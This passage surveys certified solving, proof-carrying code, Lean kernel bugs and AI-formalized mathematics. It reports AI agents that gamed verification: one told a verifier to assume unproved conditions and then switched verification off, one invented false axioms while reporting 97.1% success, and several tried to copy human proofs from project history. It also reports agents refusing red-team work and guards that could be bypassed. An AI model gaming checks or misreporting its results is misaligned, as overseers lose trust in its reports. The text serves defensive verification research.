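VeriPB, a proof format and its checker, closes such gaps with arithmetic on *pseudo-Boolean* constraints. Each constraint requires a weighted sum of variables, each 0 or 1, to be at least some whole number. A VeriPB proof can add constraints, multiply them by whole numbers, and divide them and round up. In the ring example, each edge has a variable that is 1 if the matching does not use it. Two edges meet at each point, and at least one of them must be unused. Adding the five constraints counts every edge twice, so twice the number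 of unused edges is at least 5. Dividing by 2 gives 2.5, which rounds up to 3, so at least three of the five edges are unused and no matching has more than two.

Hints like those in LRAT are not enough for this kind of reasoning. Koops and colleagues give two constraints that no values of 0 and 1 can satisfy together:

2x + 2y + 2z + u + v ≥ 5

2(1 − x) + 2(1 − y) + 2(1 − z) + u + v ≥ 5

Unit propagation makes no progress here because the terms in each constraint can add up to 8, so any one of them could be 0 and the rest could still reach 5. But u and v contribute at most 2, so the other terms must contribute at least 3. The first constraint therefore requires at least two of x, y and z to be 1, and the second requires at least two to be 0, which is impossible. If fractions were allowed, x = y = z = ½ and u = v = 1 would satisfy both constraints. The solver therefore has to log its additions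 and divisions.

These rules can also make proofs much shorter. Suppose someone claims that n + 1 pigeons can fit into n holes with at most one in each. Adding up the pigeon constraints gives at least n + 1 placements, while adding up the hole constraints gives at most n. The four-clause example used *resolution*, which derives clauses only from existing ones. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution refutations of the pigeon claim grow exponentially with n. DRAT can avoid this growth by introducing new variables, but DRAT proofs are not always practical. *Certifying Parity Reasoning Efficiently Using Pseudo-Boolean Proofs* (2022) uses VeriPB for constraints on whether the number of true variables is odd or even, because logging that reasoning in DRAT had prohibitive overhead.

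In recent measurements, logging usually slowed an optimization solver only slightly, but checking the log took much longer than solving. Vandesande, Coll and Bogaerts (2025), in *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)*, added logging to a leading solver for MaxSAT, the optimization version of SAT. They found no significant slowdown in most cases, but checking the proofs remained difficult. *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* (2025) reports that logging increased solving time by a median of 10.7%, while the median check took about six times as long as solving. Koops and colleagues improved the checker and obtained formally verified results within 20 times the solving time; SAT competitions have traditionally allowed 9 times. The groups used different solvers and problems, so their figures are not directly comparable.

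Researchers have already used the logs to find wrong answers. In the hitting-set experiments, the commercial solver Gurobi wrongly reported an optimum nine times, on four problems. Exact SCIP, which is designed to avoid rounding errors, gave four wrong results.

Other kinds of search need their own proof rules. Two graphs are *isomorphic* if renaming the points of one turns it into the other, and that renaming is the certificate. To show that no renaming works, programs compute a standard form of each graph, which is the same for both exactly when the graphs are isomorphic. *A Proof System for Graph (Non)-Isomorphism Verification* (Banković, Drecun and Marić, 2023) gives rules for proving that a program computed the standard form correctly. If a checker accepts the proofs for both graphs and the forms differ, the graphs are not isomorphic.

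### Checkers written by AI agents

Verifying even small checkers by hand can take months. Philipp gave this work to AI agents, mostly running Claude Opus 5.5, and describes the results in a November 2026 preprint. The agents wrote all the code and proofs, and no human reviewed them. A human decided what to build and reviewed the specifications.

The main target was Verus, a tool that verifies programs written in Rust. Verus turns a program and its specification into queries for a solver called z3 and accepts the program if z3 returns "unsatisfiable" for all of them. An agent rewarded for getting programs past Verus could therefore exploit a bug in z3. The queries also involve arithmetic and other theories, so the agents extended z3 to write certificates that combine LRAT-style hints with steps for those theories. They also added certificates to clingo, a solver for *answer-set programming*,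 in which users describe a search problem with rules.

For most certificate formats, the agents built two checkers. They wrote a specification and a soundness proof in Isabelle, which generated a slow reference checker. Separate agents then wrote a fast checker in Rust and used Verus to verify it against a line-by-line copy of the Isabelle specification. Once the specifications had been reviewed, software guards stopped the implementing agents from changing them. Because Verus relies on z3, Philipp also had the checkers certify the queries Verus had sent to z3 while verifying those checkers.

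Two checkers accepted 3,710 of the 3,726 queries from 20 Rust packages, and a separate program with no second implementation certified the other 16, which involve fixed-length binary numbers. These results are weak evidence about Rust code in general, because 3,533 of the queries came from the checkers themselves and the rest from 17 example packages that Philipp or an agent had written. For clingo, both checkers accepted 15,662 proofs from 15,693 runs, on benchmark families that the agents had also used during development.

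### Errors in solvers and in proof checkers

Philipp found soundness errors in three proof checkers and five solvers by comparing existing tools with the new checkers and with other solvers. The checker drat-trim treats a number with a leading zero as octal, so it turns −010 into −8. Given the clauses x₈ and ¬x₁₀, with the 10 written as 010, it finds a contradiction between x₈ and ¬x₈ and accepts a "proof" that the formula is unsatisfiable, although x₈ can be true and x₁₀ false. A companion program, lrat-check, accepted an empty clause with no hints. The third checker, lrat-trim, accepted a proof that used x ∨ ¬x, which is always true, as if it forced a value.

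Clingo's search engine, clasp, reported "unsatisfiable" for a problem with two solutions, and in another case reported a solution as optimal when a better one existed. Errors in z3 and two other solvers also led to false reports of "unsatisfiable". None of these errors affected the queries that Philipp had certified.

Even a perfect proof checker would miss an error in the solver Sundance. A user can state x = 1 temporarily, withdraw it and then state x = 2. Sundance ignored the withdrawal and produced a valid refutation of "x = 1 and x = 2", which Philipp's verified LRAT checker accepted. To catch this error, a checker has to read the user's original input instead of the solver's translation of it.

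### Attacks on the process

The agents' own tests missed serious errors. One of their tools checks that the queries Verus sends to z3 match the program Verus is verifying. Four of six independent reviews found errors in its specification, although the tool had reported full success every time. One reviewer built a false query that the tools reported as both valid and certified, because two of them split the same text into symbols differently.

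Philipp also ran a *red-team test*, a deliberate attempt to get false results accepted. Some AI agents refused to act as attackers, so the test mostly used a fixed list of planted defects. The LRAT checkers rejected all five false certificates, and the tool for matching queries stopped all 39 attacks on it. But the software and rules that policed the agents leaked in six places:

- The guard on frozen specifications blocked the agents' editing tools but not ordinary shell commands.
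- The scanner for forbidden proof shortcuts skipped some file types and missed an instruction to assume something false, from which anything follows.
- The same scanner read one line at a time and missed a shortcut split across two lines.
- No tool looked for meaningless tests, and all seven planted ones passed.
- No rule required agents to run the tool for matching queries. They had run it only because their instructions said so.
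- A planted change to the code that prints the verdict could make it print "verified" for a rejected proof.

Philipp repaired all six, and no planted defect got through in a second run. However, he aimed the repairs at those defects, and two new variants had already got past the first repair of the printing code. The guards also run under the same user account as the agents, so an agent could still deliberately disable them.

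The trusted base still includes Isabelle's core and code generator, the compilers, several input readers that no human has reviewed, the code that prints verdicts, and the guards. It also includes the first stages of Verus's translation, and Philipp knows of three soundness bugs in the version used. The Isabelle specifications are about 2,500 lines long, their Verus copies are about the same length, and nobody has proved that the two match. Reviewing agents from the same model family as the authors may miss the same errors. Even a correct specification can allow sabotage. The LRAT specification requires only soundness, so a checker that secretly rejected some valid certificates would still satisfy it.

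## Code and theorems delivered with machine-checked proofs

A solver's certificate concerns one formula, but a producer can also deliver a program with a proof about its behavior on every input. The user checks the proof once and can then run the program repeatedly. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) proposed this approach, called *proof-carrying code*, for code that users want to run inside an operating system, where one stray write to memory can corrupt other programs' data.

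An operating system can instead interpret untrusted code and check every step, or insert instructions that check each memory access, but both methods slow the code down every time it runs. A digital signature adds little overhead but shows only who produced the code, and even trusted people make mistakes, as Necula (1997) points out in *Proof-Carrying Code*.

Proof-carrying code works in four steps:

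1. The consumer, here the operating system, publishes a *safety policy*. It contains a precondition, which states what the consumer guarantees when it calls the code, the axioms and rules that a proof may use, and a program called the *condition generator*.
2. The producer runs the generator on the finished machine code. The output is a formula, the *safety condition*, which is true only if the code cannot break the policy.
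3. The producer proves the formula and attaches the proof to the code.
4. The consumer runs the generator again on the code it received and checks that the proof proves the resulting formula. If it does, the consumer runs the code without any further checks.

### A proof about seven instructions

Necula and Lee give the example of an operating system that keeps a table with an entry for each user. An entry has two words of 8 bytes each, a tag and a data word. The owner may read both words, may change the data word only if the tag is not 0, and may not touch anything else. The system calls the user's code with the address of the entry in register r0. This program adds 1 to the data word if the tag allows it:

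    1   r1 = r0 + 8
    2   r0 = memory[r0 + 8]      (the data word)
    3   r2 = memory[r1 − 8]      (the tag)
    4   r0 = r0 + 1
    5   if r2 = 0, go to 7
    6   memory[r1] = r0
    7   return

The generator works from the bottom up. Line 6 writes to address r1, so r1 must be writable. Line 5 skips the write when r2 is 0, so r1 must be writable only if r2 is not 0. Line 4 changes nothing that matters here. Line 3 requires r1 − 8 to be readable and replaces r2 in the condition with the contents of that address. Line 2 requires r0 + 8 to be readable, and line 1 replaces r1 with r0 + 8. The safety condition is that whenever the precondition holds:

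- r0 + 8 is readable;
- r0 + 8 − 8 is readable;
- if memory[r0 + 8 − 8] is not 0, then r0 + 8 is writable.

The precondition guarantees all of this for r0 itself, so the proof only has to show that r0 + 8 − 8 equals r0. Even this step needs a rule, because 64-bit addition wraps around at 2⁶⁴, so the equation holds only for values that fit in a register. The precondition therefore also states that r0 fits in a register.

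If the producer left out line 5, the condition would require r0 + 8 to be writable regardless of the tag, which doesn't follow from the precondition, so no proof would exist. If an attacker deleted line 5 after the producer had attached a proof, the check would fail, because the consumer computes the condition from the code it received and the old proof would not match. An attacker can make changes that still pass the check, but only if the changed code is also safe.

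The proof checker took about five pages of C, and it checked this proof in 1.4 milliseconds.

### Packet filters

Necula and Lee tested the method on *packet filters*, small programs that inspect each arriving network packet and decide whether an application should receive it. Their policy let a filter read only the packet and a small scratch area, write only to the scratch area, and jump only forwards. The last rule guarantees that the filter stops. They wrote four filters by hand in assembly language for a 175-megahertz workstation. The sizes in the table include the code, the proof and the symbol table that the checker needs.

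| Packets the filter accepts | Instructions | Size in bytes | Time to check the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 ms |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 ms |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 ms |
| TCP packets to one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 ms |

The filters delivered with proofs ran about ten times faster than filters for the standard interpreter of the time, and also faster than filters with inserted guards. Checking the proof takes time at the start, but the TCP filter ran fast enough to make up that time after 1,200 packets compared with the interpreter and after 28,000 compared with the guards. The network in the experiment carried about 1,000 packets a second, so both took less than half a minute.

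Necula and Lee's theorem prover, which they call a toy, took 5 to 10 seconds to produce a proof when all went well. Sometimes it couldn't finish until a programmer gave it another axiom about arithmetic, such as that a number greater than 0 is also at least 0. That axiom is harmless, but a false one could allow a proof that an unsafe program is safe, so the consumer has to decide which axioms a proof may use.

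The filters contain no loops. For code with loops, the producer must also supply *invariants*, statements that hold every time the program returns to the start of a loop. Necula's example is an assembly routine that adds up a list of numbers. The safety condition then requires that the invariant holds when the loop begins and that each pass preserves it, so the consumer doesn't have to trust the invariant. Finding invariants and proofs for larger programs remained the main obstacle to using the method widely.

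The policy covers safety and does not require a filter to select the right packets. Necula and Lee simplified by hand the formula that locates the port number in a TCP packet. If they had made a mistake, the filter might have read the wrong bytes, and the checker would still have accepted the filter as long as those bytes were inside the packet.

### A smaller trusted base

The consumer no longer has to trust the producer, but does have to trust the condition generator and the policy's rules, both of which grow when the method handles a real programming language. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (Appel, Michael and colleagues, 2003) puts the trusted base of SpecialJ, a proof-carrying code system for Java, at 36,000 lines, compared with 50,000 to 200,000 for conventional Java systems. Early web browsers that ran Java had averaged about one security bug per 3,000 lines.

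Appel and colleagues reduced the trusted base to 2,668 lines with *foundational* proof-carrying code. They removed the condition generator and the rules about programming languages from the trusted base and kept only ordinary logic, arithmetic and a description of the processor. The description defines how each instruction changes the registers and memory. An instruction that would break the memory policy has no next step, and a program is safe if every state it can reach has a next step. The producer must prove safety from these definitions, along with any rule about types or programming languages that the proof uses.

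The checker makes up 803 lines of the trusted base and is written in C. The other 1,865 lines, about 70%, state the logic and the safety theorem, and most of them describe the Sparc processor. Every definition the theorem uses must be trusted, because an attacker could otherwise replace the theorem with an irrelevant one. Definitions that appear only in the proof need not be trusted, because the checker tests them before using them.

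The checker uses no library functions, to avoid depending on other people's code that might contain bugs, and makes only two calls to the operating system, one to read its input and one to quit. It compiles to 3,900 machine instructions, few enough for a determined person to read through to check whether the compiler had inserted something malicious. Keeping the checker this simple makes the proofs larger. A sample set of lemmas came to 287,285 lines, although the checker processed it in less than ten seconds on a computer of the time.

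### How a proof assistant checks a theorem

Mathematicians use proof assistants in much the same way. In Lean, the trusted checker is a small core called the *kernel*. It treats each statement as a type and each proof of the statement as an object of that type. A proof of "A implies B", for instance, is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. If f proves that A implies B and g proves that B implies C, then applying f and then g proves that A implies C. The kernel only has to confirm that the types fit. It would reject applying g and then f, because g produces a proof of C and f needs a proof of A.

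People and AI agents rarely write these objects by hand. They use *tactics*, programs that search for a proof and construct the object. A buggy tactic may fail to find a proof, but the kernel should reject any invalid proof the tactic builds.

Authors can also leave gaps in a Lean file with the word *sorry*, which stands for a missing proof. Lean prints a warning but accepts the theorem, so an author can work on a long proof in any order. An author can also declare an *axiom*, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Most mathematics in Lean rests on three standard axioms, but a careless or dishonest author can add a false one and derive anything from it. Appel and colleagues show that in their own system, a single declaration can serve as a proof of every formula.

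Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on, and a theorem with a gap shows *sorry* in the list. But a Lean file can contain *metaprograms*, such as tactics, which are programs that run while Lean processes the file. Metaprograms run in the same process as the kernel, so a malicious one can interfere with the check. A reader who sees no errors in a stranger's file therefore cannot be sure that the proof is valid.

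Lean's developers recommend a tool called comparator for checking proofs from untrusted producers. The reader writes a short challenge file that states the theorem, with *sorry* in place of the proof. Comparator exports the producer's proof as plain data, confirms that it proves the same statement with only permitted axioms, and has a kernel check it in a separate process. The reader can also run nanoda, an independently written checker. *Lean4Lean*, another such checker, is written in Lean so that its author can prove properties of it. According to *Lean4Lean* (2024), that work exposed a soundness bug, which has since been fixed.

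### False proofs that passed

In January 2026, Lean users discussed a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that had passed SafeVerify, another tool that compares a submission with a challenge file (Zulip Chat Archive, 2026). One participant agreed that comparator was safer, but thought the kernel's built-in handling of natural numbers also looked faulty.

Two kernel bugs followed in July. According to release notes published on 22 July (Lean, 2026), Patrick Hulin, working with the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, found a way for a metaprogram to make the kernel accept a proof of *False*, from which every other statement follows. The attack worked only from inside the kernel's process, where metaprograms could already bypass proof checking by cruder means, and it did not affect comparator.

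The bug that came to light a few days later did. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the forum user skybrian quotes the developers' account. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, with no *sorry* in it. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of *False* and reported it, and the developers had a fix within an hour. The kernel had failed to check some parts of definitions that nest one data type inside another. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-72844*, an entry in a catalogue of security flaws, records that the resulting proof of *False* depends on no axioms, so a reader who inspected the list of axioms would not have found the problem.

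Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* reports that the false disproof also passed nanoda, even though nanoda did not have this bug. According to Lean's notes of 28 July, nanoda had an unrelated bug, and Kumar had shown how one proof could exploit both. Nanoda's developers had only just fixed their bug.

A second checker protects well against accidents, because an honest mistake in a proof is unlikely to trigger a different bug in each checker. It protects less well against a person or a search process that can study both. It also cannot detect a wrong definition, because both checkers receive the same one. Appel and colleagues saw this limit in their own system. They could run a proof through two checkers, but the checker was only a third of the trusted base, and nobody had written a second version of the rest.

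Bugs outside the kernel can matter too. In September, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed Lean marking an implausibly short proof of the theorem as correct. The flaw was in a function that cuts pieces out of text, and it affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. The security company Trail of Bits found it while using GPT-5.6 to try out a code review method.

People quickly found the error because nobody was likely to believe a sudden disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The same bug could have supported a faulty proof of a minor lemma that everyone expected to be true, and readers would have had little reason to check it.

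### Agents that changed the question

An agent can get past a bug-free checker by changing what it has to prove. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes agents that wrote security software in SPARK, a subset of the programming language Ada with tools that can prove properties of programs. When one agent could not prove some conditions, it told the verifier to assume them and reported success. Philipp added a rule against this to the agent's instructions, but the agent then switched off verification for many sections of code. Philipp could not ban this entirely, because code that handles network connections needs verification switched off.

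In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026) met similar problems on a larger scale and replaced instructions with automatic checks. Their system, CryptoProver, gives a coding agent a library and has the agent write proofs for Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. Its main target was curve25519-dalek, a cryptographic library that the messaging app Signal uses. People had already verified this library, so the agent's proof could be compared with a human one.

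For an early version, Sun and colleagues replaced the existing proofs with Verus's equivalent of *sorry*, which left 1,178 gaps. After running for 52 hours at a cost of $1,452, the agent reported that it had verified 97.1% of the library. An audit found that 11 of its proofs rested on axioms it had invented. Ten of these axioms were false, and the other was true but unproved. One axiom stated that any string of bytes is the compressed form of any point on the curve. Another five proofs worked in their own module but broke proofs in others. The agent had checked one module at a time, so its results did not show these failures.

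The fabrications that Sun and colleagues traced all came from long sessions in which the agent kept rereading its own earlier work. In a fresh session, the same model correctly stated and proved all 11 properties it had faked, for $45.

The instructions had forbidden new axioms and broken modules, but no program enforced either rule. A program did enforce the rule against changing the specification, and the agent never bypassed that check in 451 rounds of work. Sun and colleagues therefore added more checks, which they call *gates*. In the final version, a program applies all eight gates after every round and ignores the agent's own report of whether it succeeded.

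| Failure | Gate | What the gate requires |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming progress without closing a gap | Admit-count | The number of gaps has fallen |
| Inventing an axiom | Axiom-drift | Every axiom's name was there at the start |
| Weakening the specification | Spec-drift | The specification matches the original byte for byte |
| Breaking another module | Sibling-Verus | The surrounding area and every edited file still pass Verus |
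| Tampering with the checker | Tooling-drift | The checking programs and settings have not changed |
| Copying the human proof from old versions | Git-recovery | The agent ran no command that reads code from the project's history |
| Editing files outside the task | Frozen-edit | Protected files have not changed |
| Telling Verus to assume a result or skip a function | Forbidden-construct | The number of such instructions has not risen |

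The axiom gate compares only the names of axioms, so an agent could keep an axiom's name and change its statement. In the main experiment, the axioms are in protected files, so the gate on those files prevents this.

### CryptoProver's main result

In the main experiment, people set the contracts that state what each of the library's public functions must do, and a trusted collection of definitions, arithmetic facts and axioms. The agent had to write everything between the two, including the intermediate specifications. The risk in this is limited, because if an intermediate specification were too weak, the proofs of the public contracts that relied on it would fail.

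CryptoProver finished in 11.4 hours at a recorded cost of $466.99. A fresh installation of Verus confirmed 2,031 checks with no errors. The result had no gaps, left the running code unchanged, and took all 48 of its axioms from the trusted collection. Sun and colleagues then ran the same model without their software and gates. It stopped after 7.4 hours and $1,117 and reported that it had finished, but seven errors remained. It had tried 38 times to look through the project's history, where it might have found the human proof.

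Parts that pass verification separately can still fail when combined. In a side experiment, several agents worked in parallel on 23 lemmas from one file, and each agent could use the other lemmas before anyone had proved them. The agents proved 11 of the lemmas, and each group of proofs passed its own check. When the software combined the groups, Verus rejected the file because some of the proofs depended on one another in a circle.

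The library's original developers reported that three people had needed five months of focused work. Sun and colleagues warn against comparing this directly with the 11.4 hours. The five months are calendar time for a whole project, while the 11.4 hours began after people had supplied the contracts and the trusted collection, divided the work into targets and chosen their order. Sun and colleagues also tuned the gates on this library, and each of their results comes from a single run. A second model also completed the task, in 62 hours. The agent took 15 minutes and $4.14 to verify chacha20, a library nobody had verified before, once people had written the specification.

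The gates stop only the failures that their designers thought of. The proofs cover only what the contracts state, and do not show that the library is secure or that an attacker cannot learn a key by timing its operations. For example, in a program for SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, one of Philipp's agents swapped two fields in the calculation of the encryption keys. Every proof succeeded because no specification mentioned the order of the fields. The mistake surfaced when the program exchanged its first encrypted packet with the standard software, OpenSSH.

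### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

Research mathematics now comes in quantities that make such checks valuable. In October 2026, OpenAI released a collection of AI-generated mathematics manuscripts. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) reports 719 manuscripts in 372 families, while *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, 2026) reports 722.

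According to OpenAI's repository, about 42% of the main results have Lean formalizations. This percentage doesn't cover the other theorems in the manuscripts. A reader has to check the remaining main results by hand or formalize them first, and OpenAI warns that some of these "could have issues". Eigner and colleagues doubt that human referees could read so much in a reasonable time.

For a result with a Lean proof, a referee can state the theorem in a challenge file and run versions of comparator and nanoda that include the July fixes. If both accept the proof, the referee can believe the formal statement without following the argument. The referee still has to compare that statement with the manuscript. Eigner and colleagues note that the two differed in a published Lean formalization of a claimed proof about the Navier–Stokes equations.

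## When the proved statement differs from the claim

A sound checker guarantees that an accepted result meets its specification. But a person or, increasingly, an AI system first has to translate the author's claim into that specification. The checker can't detect a mistake in the translation because the original claim isn't part of its input.

Eigner and colleagues distinguish two ways in which the translation can succeed. A formal version is *statement-faithful* if it establishes the claim with the same objects, conditions and conclusion, including every number. It must also keep "every" and "some" in the same order. For the whole numbers, "every number has a larger one" is true, but "some number is larger than every other" is false. Everything the claim mentions must also exist. A formal version is *argument-faithful* if its proof also follows the author's reasoning. A faithful statement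 is enough for a reader who wants to know whether a theorem is true, but an author who wants to check their written proof also needs a faithful argument.

### A false proof translated into a correct one

*Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) describes a small experiment that shows how the proved statement can differ from the claim. The theorem was that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, which is true because the polynomial equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). The written proof instead factored it as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and argued that neither factor can be negative. Both statements are wrong. At x = 0 the polynomial is 1, but the product is −1 because x − 1 is negative.

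The experimenters asked ChatGPT (GPT-6 Astra) to write this argument as a Lean proof. ChatGPT replaced the argument's incorrect factors with the correct ones, and Lean accepted the result. A user who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof could easily conclude that the original written argument was correct.

AI systems that translate written proofs into Lean typically revise their code until Lean accepts it. If the written proof is wrong, they can finish only by finding a different proof. Lean does not compare the two proofs, so a translation that silently repairs the original still counts as a success.

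A statement can also change when it is translated into Lean. Bastounis and colleagues give the example of a translator that turns "there are infinitely many odd numbers" into "there are infinitely many prime numbers". Lean would accept a proof of either statement.

### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for settling whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, announced a proof that such a flow can break down, with a 166-page written version and a Lean formalization. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, GPT-6 Astra took 17 hours to formalize and verify the result.

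According to its description, the main theorem in OpenAI's Lean code, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, is that for every positive viscosity, there is a smooth starting flow and a smooth outside force for which no smooth solution with bounded energy lasts for all time. A second theorem covers flows that are periodic in space. The description also presents the code as a formalization of the paper's results. Bastounis and colleagues tested this claim and found places where the paper and the code prove different things.

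One example is a lemma about functions on a torus, which here means a square that wraps around at its edges. If F is a function with average 0, and φ is the function with average 0 whose rate of change in a certain fixed direction is F, the lemma bounds the size of φ and its derivatives up to order m. The paper's bound depends on F and its derivatives up to order m + 4, while the closest theorem in the Lean code needs derivatives up to order m + 5.

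The difference comes from how each proof adds up waves. Both split F into waves of different frequencies k and use the derivatives of F to show that the high-frequency waves are small. Each derivative improves the bound on a wave's height by a factor of about 1 + |k|. Solving for φ can lose one of these factors, and taking m derivatives of φ can lose m more. With m + 4 derivatives of F, three factors remain in the paper's proof, so the waves shrink like 1/(1 + |k|)³. In two dimensions, that is fast enough for the sum over all frequencies to be finite. The Lean proof uses a general-purpose lemma that requires four remaining factors, so it needs one more derivative of F.

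The Lean bound is weaker because it requires more information about F. If F has small derivatives up to order m + 4 but a very large one of order m + 5, the paper's lemma still gives a good bound on φ, while the Lean theorem does not. The formal proof is unaffected, since Lean checked every later step using the weaker bound. But Lean never checked the paper's lemma, and Bastounis and colleagues take no position on whether the written proof is correct.

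In a second case, the Lean proof differs from the paper in its argument as well as its bound. The paper compares two solutions and uses a published theorem to bound the effect of their pressure difference in terms of a single measure of how far apart the velocities are. The Lean proof avoids that theorem but needs an extra derivative. Its bound therefore also depends on how sharply the velocity difference varies from place to place, and it does not imply the paper's bound.

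Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* ("Formula and code do not match") reports that the team noticed the discrepancy only after two weeks of detailed checking, and that OpenAI has confirmed it. When the team named the suspect passage and asked GPT-6 Astra to look for discrepancies, the model described each of these two in a little over three minutes. AI can therefore help find such mismatches, at least in passages that people already suspect.

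OpenAI has said that its models may have produced two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and his paper grants that Lean shows the theorem is correct. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who works with Lean, said that AI companies are doing only one part of the job.

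### Which readers need the written argument

A reader who only wants to know whether the main theorem is true can ignore the paper's lemmas, but still has to check that the final Lean statement, with all its definitions, matches the Clay problem. This is far less work than reading 166 pages, but people do get such statements wrong. In January 2026, a Lean user in the Zulip Chat Archive thought there was a mistake in an earlier formal statement of the Navier–Stokes problem, on which somebody had based a claimed proof. He remembered the collection it came from as mostly AI-generated.

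Public claims can also go further than the theorem behind them. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that pure Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, exists, and described this as part of another Clay problem. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a hostile blog post, objects that the official problem text excludes "weak existence", in which a limit exists but nobody has established its required properties. According to the post, the released Lean code proves only weak existence. If so, the proof may be valid without settling the part of the problem that OpenAI named.

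Readers who want to use or understand the argument need more. A mathematician who uses the m + 4 bound from the Navier–Stokes paper elsewhere relies on a lemma that Lean has not checked. Most mathematicians also want to learn ideas from a proof, as well as know that the result is true. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), James Maynard of Oxford says it has been very difficult to extract any human understanding from this proof. An explanation that doesn't match the checked proof makes that understanding even harder to get.

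### Why no program can always translate faithfully

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a general limit on translation. They imagine a textbook author who considers equations with a number n and several unknowns. For each equation, the author defines N as the smallest n for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). The author then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

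The equation x + y + n = 3 has solutions when n is 0, 1, 2 or 3, but none when n is 4, so N is 4 and r is 1/5. The equation x + y = n has a solution for every n, such as x = n and y = 0, so N does not exist and the remark is about an undefined number.

A Lean translation can hide this problem. Lean's mathematical library has a function that returns the smallest member of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. If a translator uses this function, the missing N becomes 0, r becomes 1, and Lean accepts the remark.

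To translate faithfully, a program would first have to find out whether N exists. By the theorem, no program can do this for every equation once there are nine or more unknowns. This is because, for any program, there is a polynomial equation that has a solution for a given n exactly when the program stops on input n. So N exists exactly when the program runs forever on some input.

No computer can always determine whether a program will stop, and even a machine that could do so would not always be able to answer this question. It could test the inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on until it found N, but if N did not exist, it would go on testing forever. The theorem rules out any method that always works. Bastounis and colleagues also show that more complicated definitions lead to ever harder versions of the problem, without limit.

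This worst-case result applies to a translator that must handle every possible text correctly, either by translating it or by reporting that no faithful translation exists. A translator that may also answer "undecided" can avoid the problem. For example, it could refuse to translate the remark about r until someone supplies a Lean proof that N exists. Like a sound checker for an incomplete certificate scheme, it would reject some good inputs but never accept a bad one. In ordinary mathematics, these rejections should rarely be a problem, because authors are expected to show that the objects they define exist.

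The theorem also doesn't explain the Navier–Stokes mismatches. Anyone who reads both versions closely can see that one uses m + 4 derivatives and the other m + 5. Eigner and colleagues infer from the theorem that a person must stay involved, but it gives no reason to think people are better than programs at deciding whether N exists. A stronger reason to involve authors is that they know which of two meanings they intended.

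### Erdős problems solved in an easier version

Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects the hundreds of open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In November 2025, Harmonic's AI system Aristotle produced a Lean proof for number 124. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Zulip Chat Archive, 2025), Buzzard asked for someone who knew the problem to confirm the formal statement before everyone got excited.

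Bloom replied that the proof was correct but that Erdős had asked two versions of the question. Aristotle had solved the easier version, which appeared in two problem collections in 1997. Erdős had asked a harder version in the original 1996 paper, and the solution did not appear to apply to it. Bloom speculated that Erdős might have miswritten the problem in 1997. The Lean statement matched a question Erdős had published, but anyone who announced that problem 124 was solved was claiming more than Aristotle had proved.

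A single ambiguous word can have the same effect. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project in which an AI agent tried 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine, which came from seven problems. Only four of the seven were unambiguously solved. Part of problem 741 concerns the "density" of a set, meaning the share of whole numbers that belong to it. The share up to some limit may keep rising and falling as the limit grows, so mathematicians also define an upper and a lower density. The agent disproved the version with exact density and proved the version with upper density. The version with lower density remains open. For problem 138, the agent resolved only a variant.

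### Fixing the claim before the proof

Eigner and colleagues turned the analysis by Bastounis and colleagues into an audit that an AI agent can carry out, with a person making certain decisions. The agent first records the claim in the author's words, along with its conditions and everything it assumes to exist. After that, nobody may change the claim without the author's approval.

One test of the first stage used the claim that the largest value of x·e⁻ˣ, for x ≥ 0, is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/e, or about 0.3679, so the claim is false if 0.37 is exact and true if it is rounded. The agent split it into two claims before running any tool. Lean then refuted the exact version and proved the rounded one, and the author has to say which was meant. Without the split, an agent seeking a success could have chosen the rounded version and reported only that the claim was proved.

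Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark keeps the Lean statement fixed. It uses a tool called comparator so that an AI system can't substitute an easier problem, even by changing the definitions the statement relies on. This does not help if the fixed statement was already wrong. Keeping the author's exact words would not have caught the flaw in Erdős's 1997 wording.

### Reading the statement back

In the next step of the audit, the agent translates each formal statement literally into ordinary language and compares the translation with the claim. This should expose mismatches such as "prime" in place of "odd", or a calculation that tests one pair of numbers when the claim covers all pairs.

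Reading the Lean definition back into ordinary language can miss the problem with the number N. A natural reading is "the smallest n for which the equation has no solution", which is what the author wrote. The reader would also have to know that the library function returns 0 when there is no such n. Eigner and colleagues check for such default values separately, and they treat the reading back as only a warning signal because it is also a translation and may be wrong.

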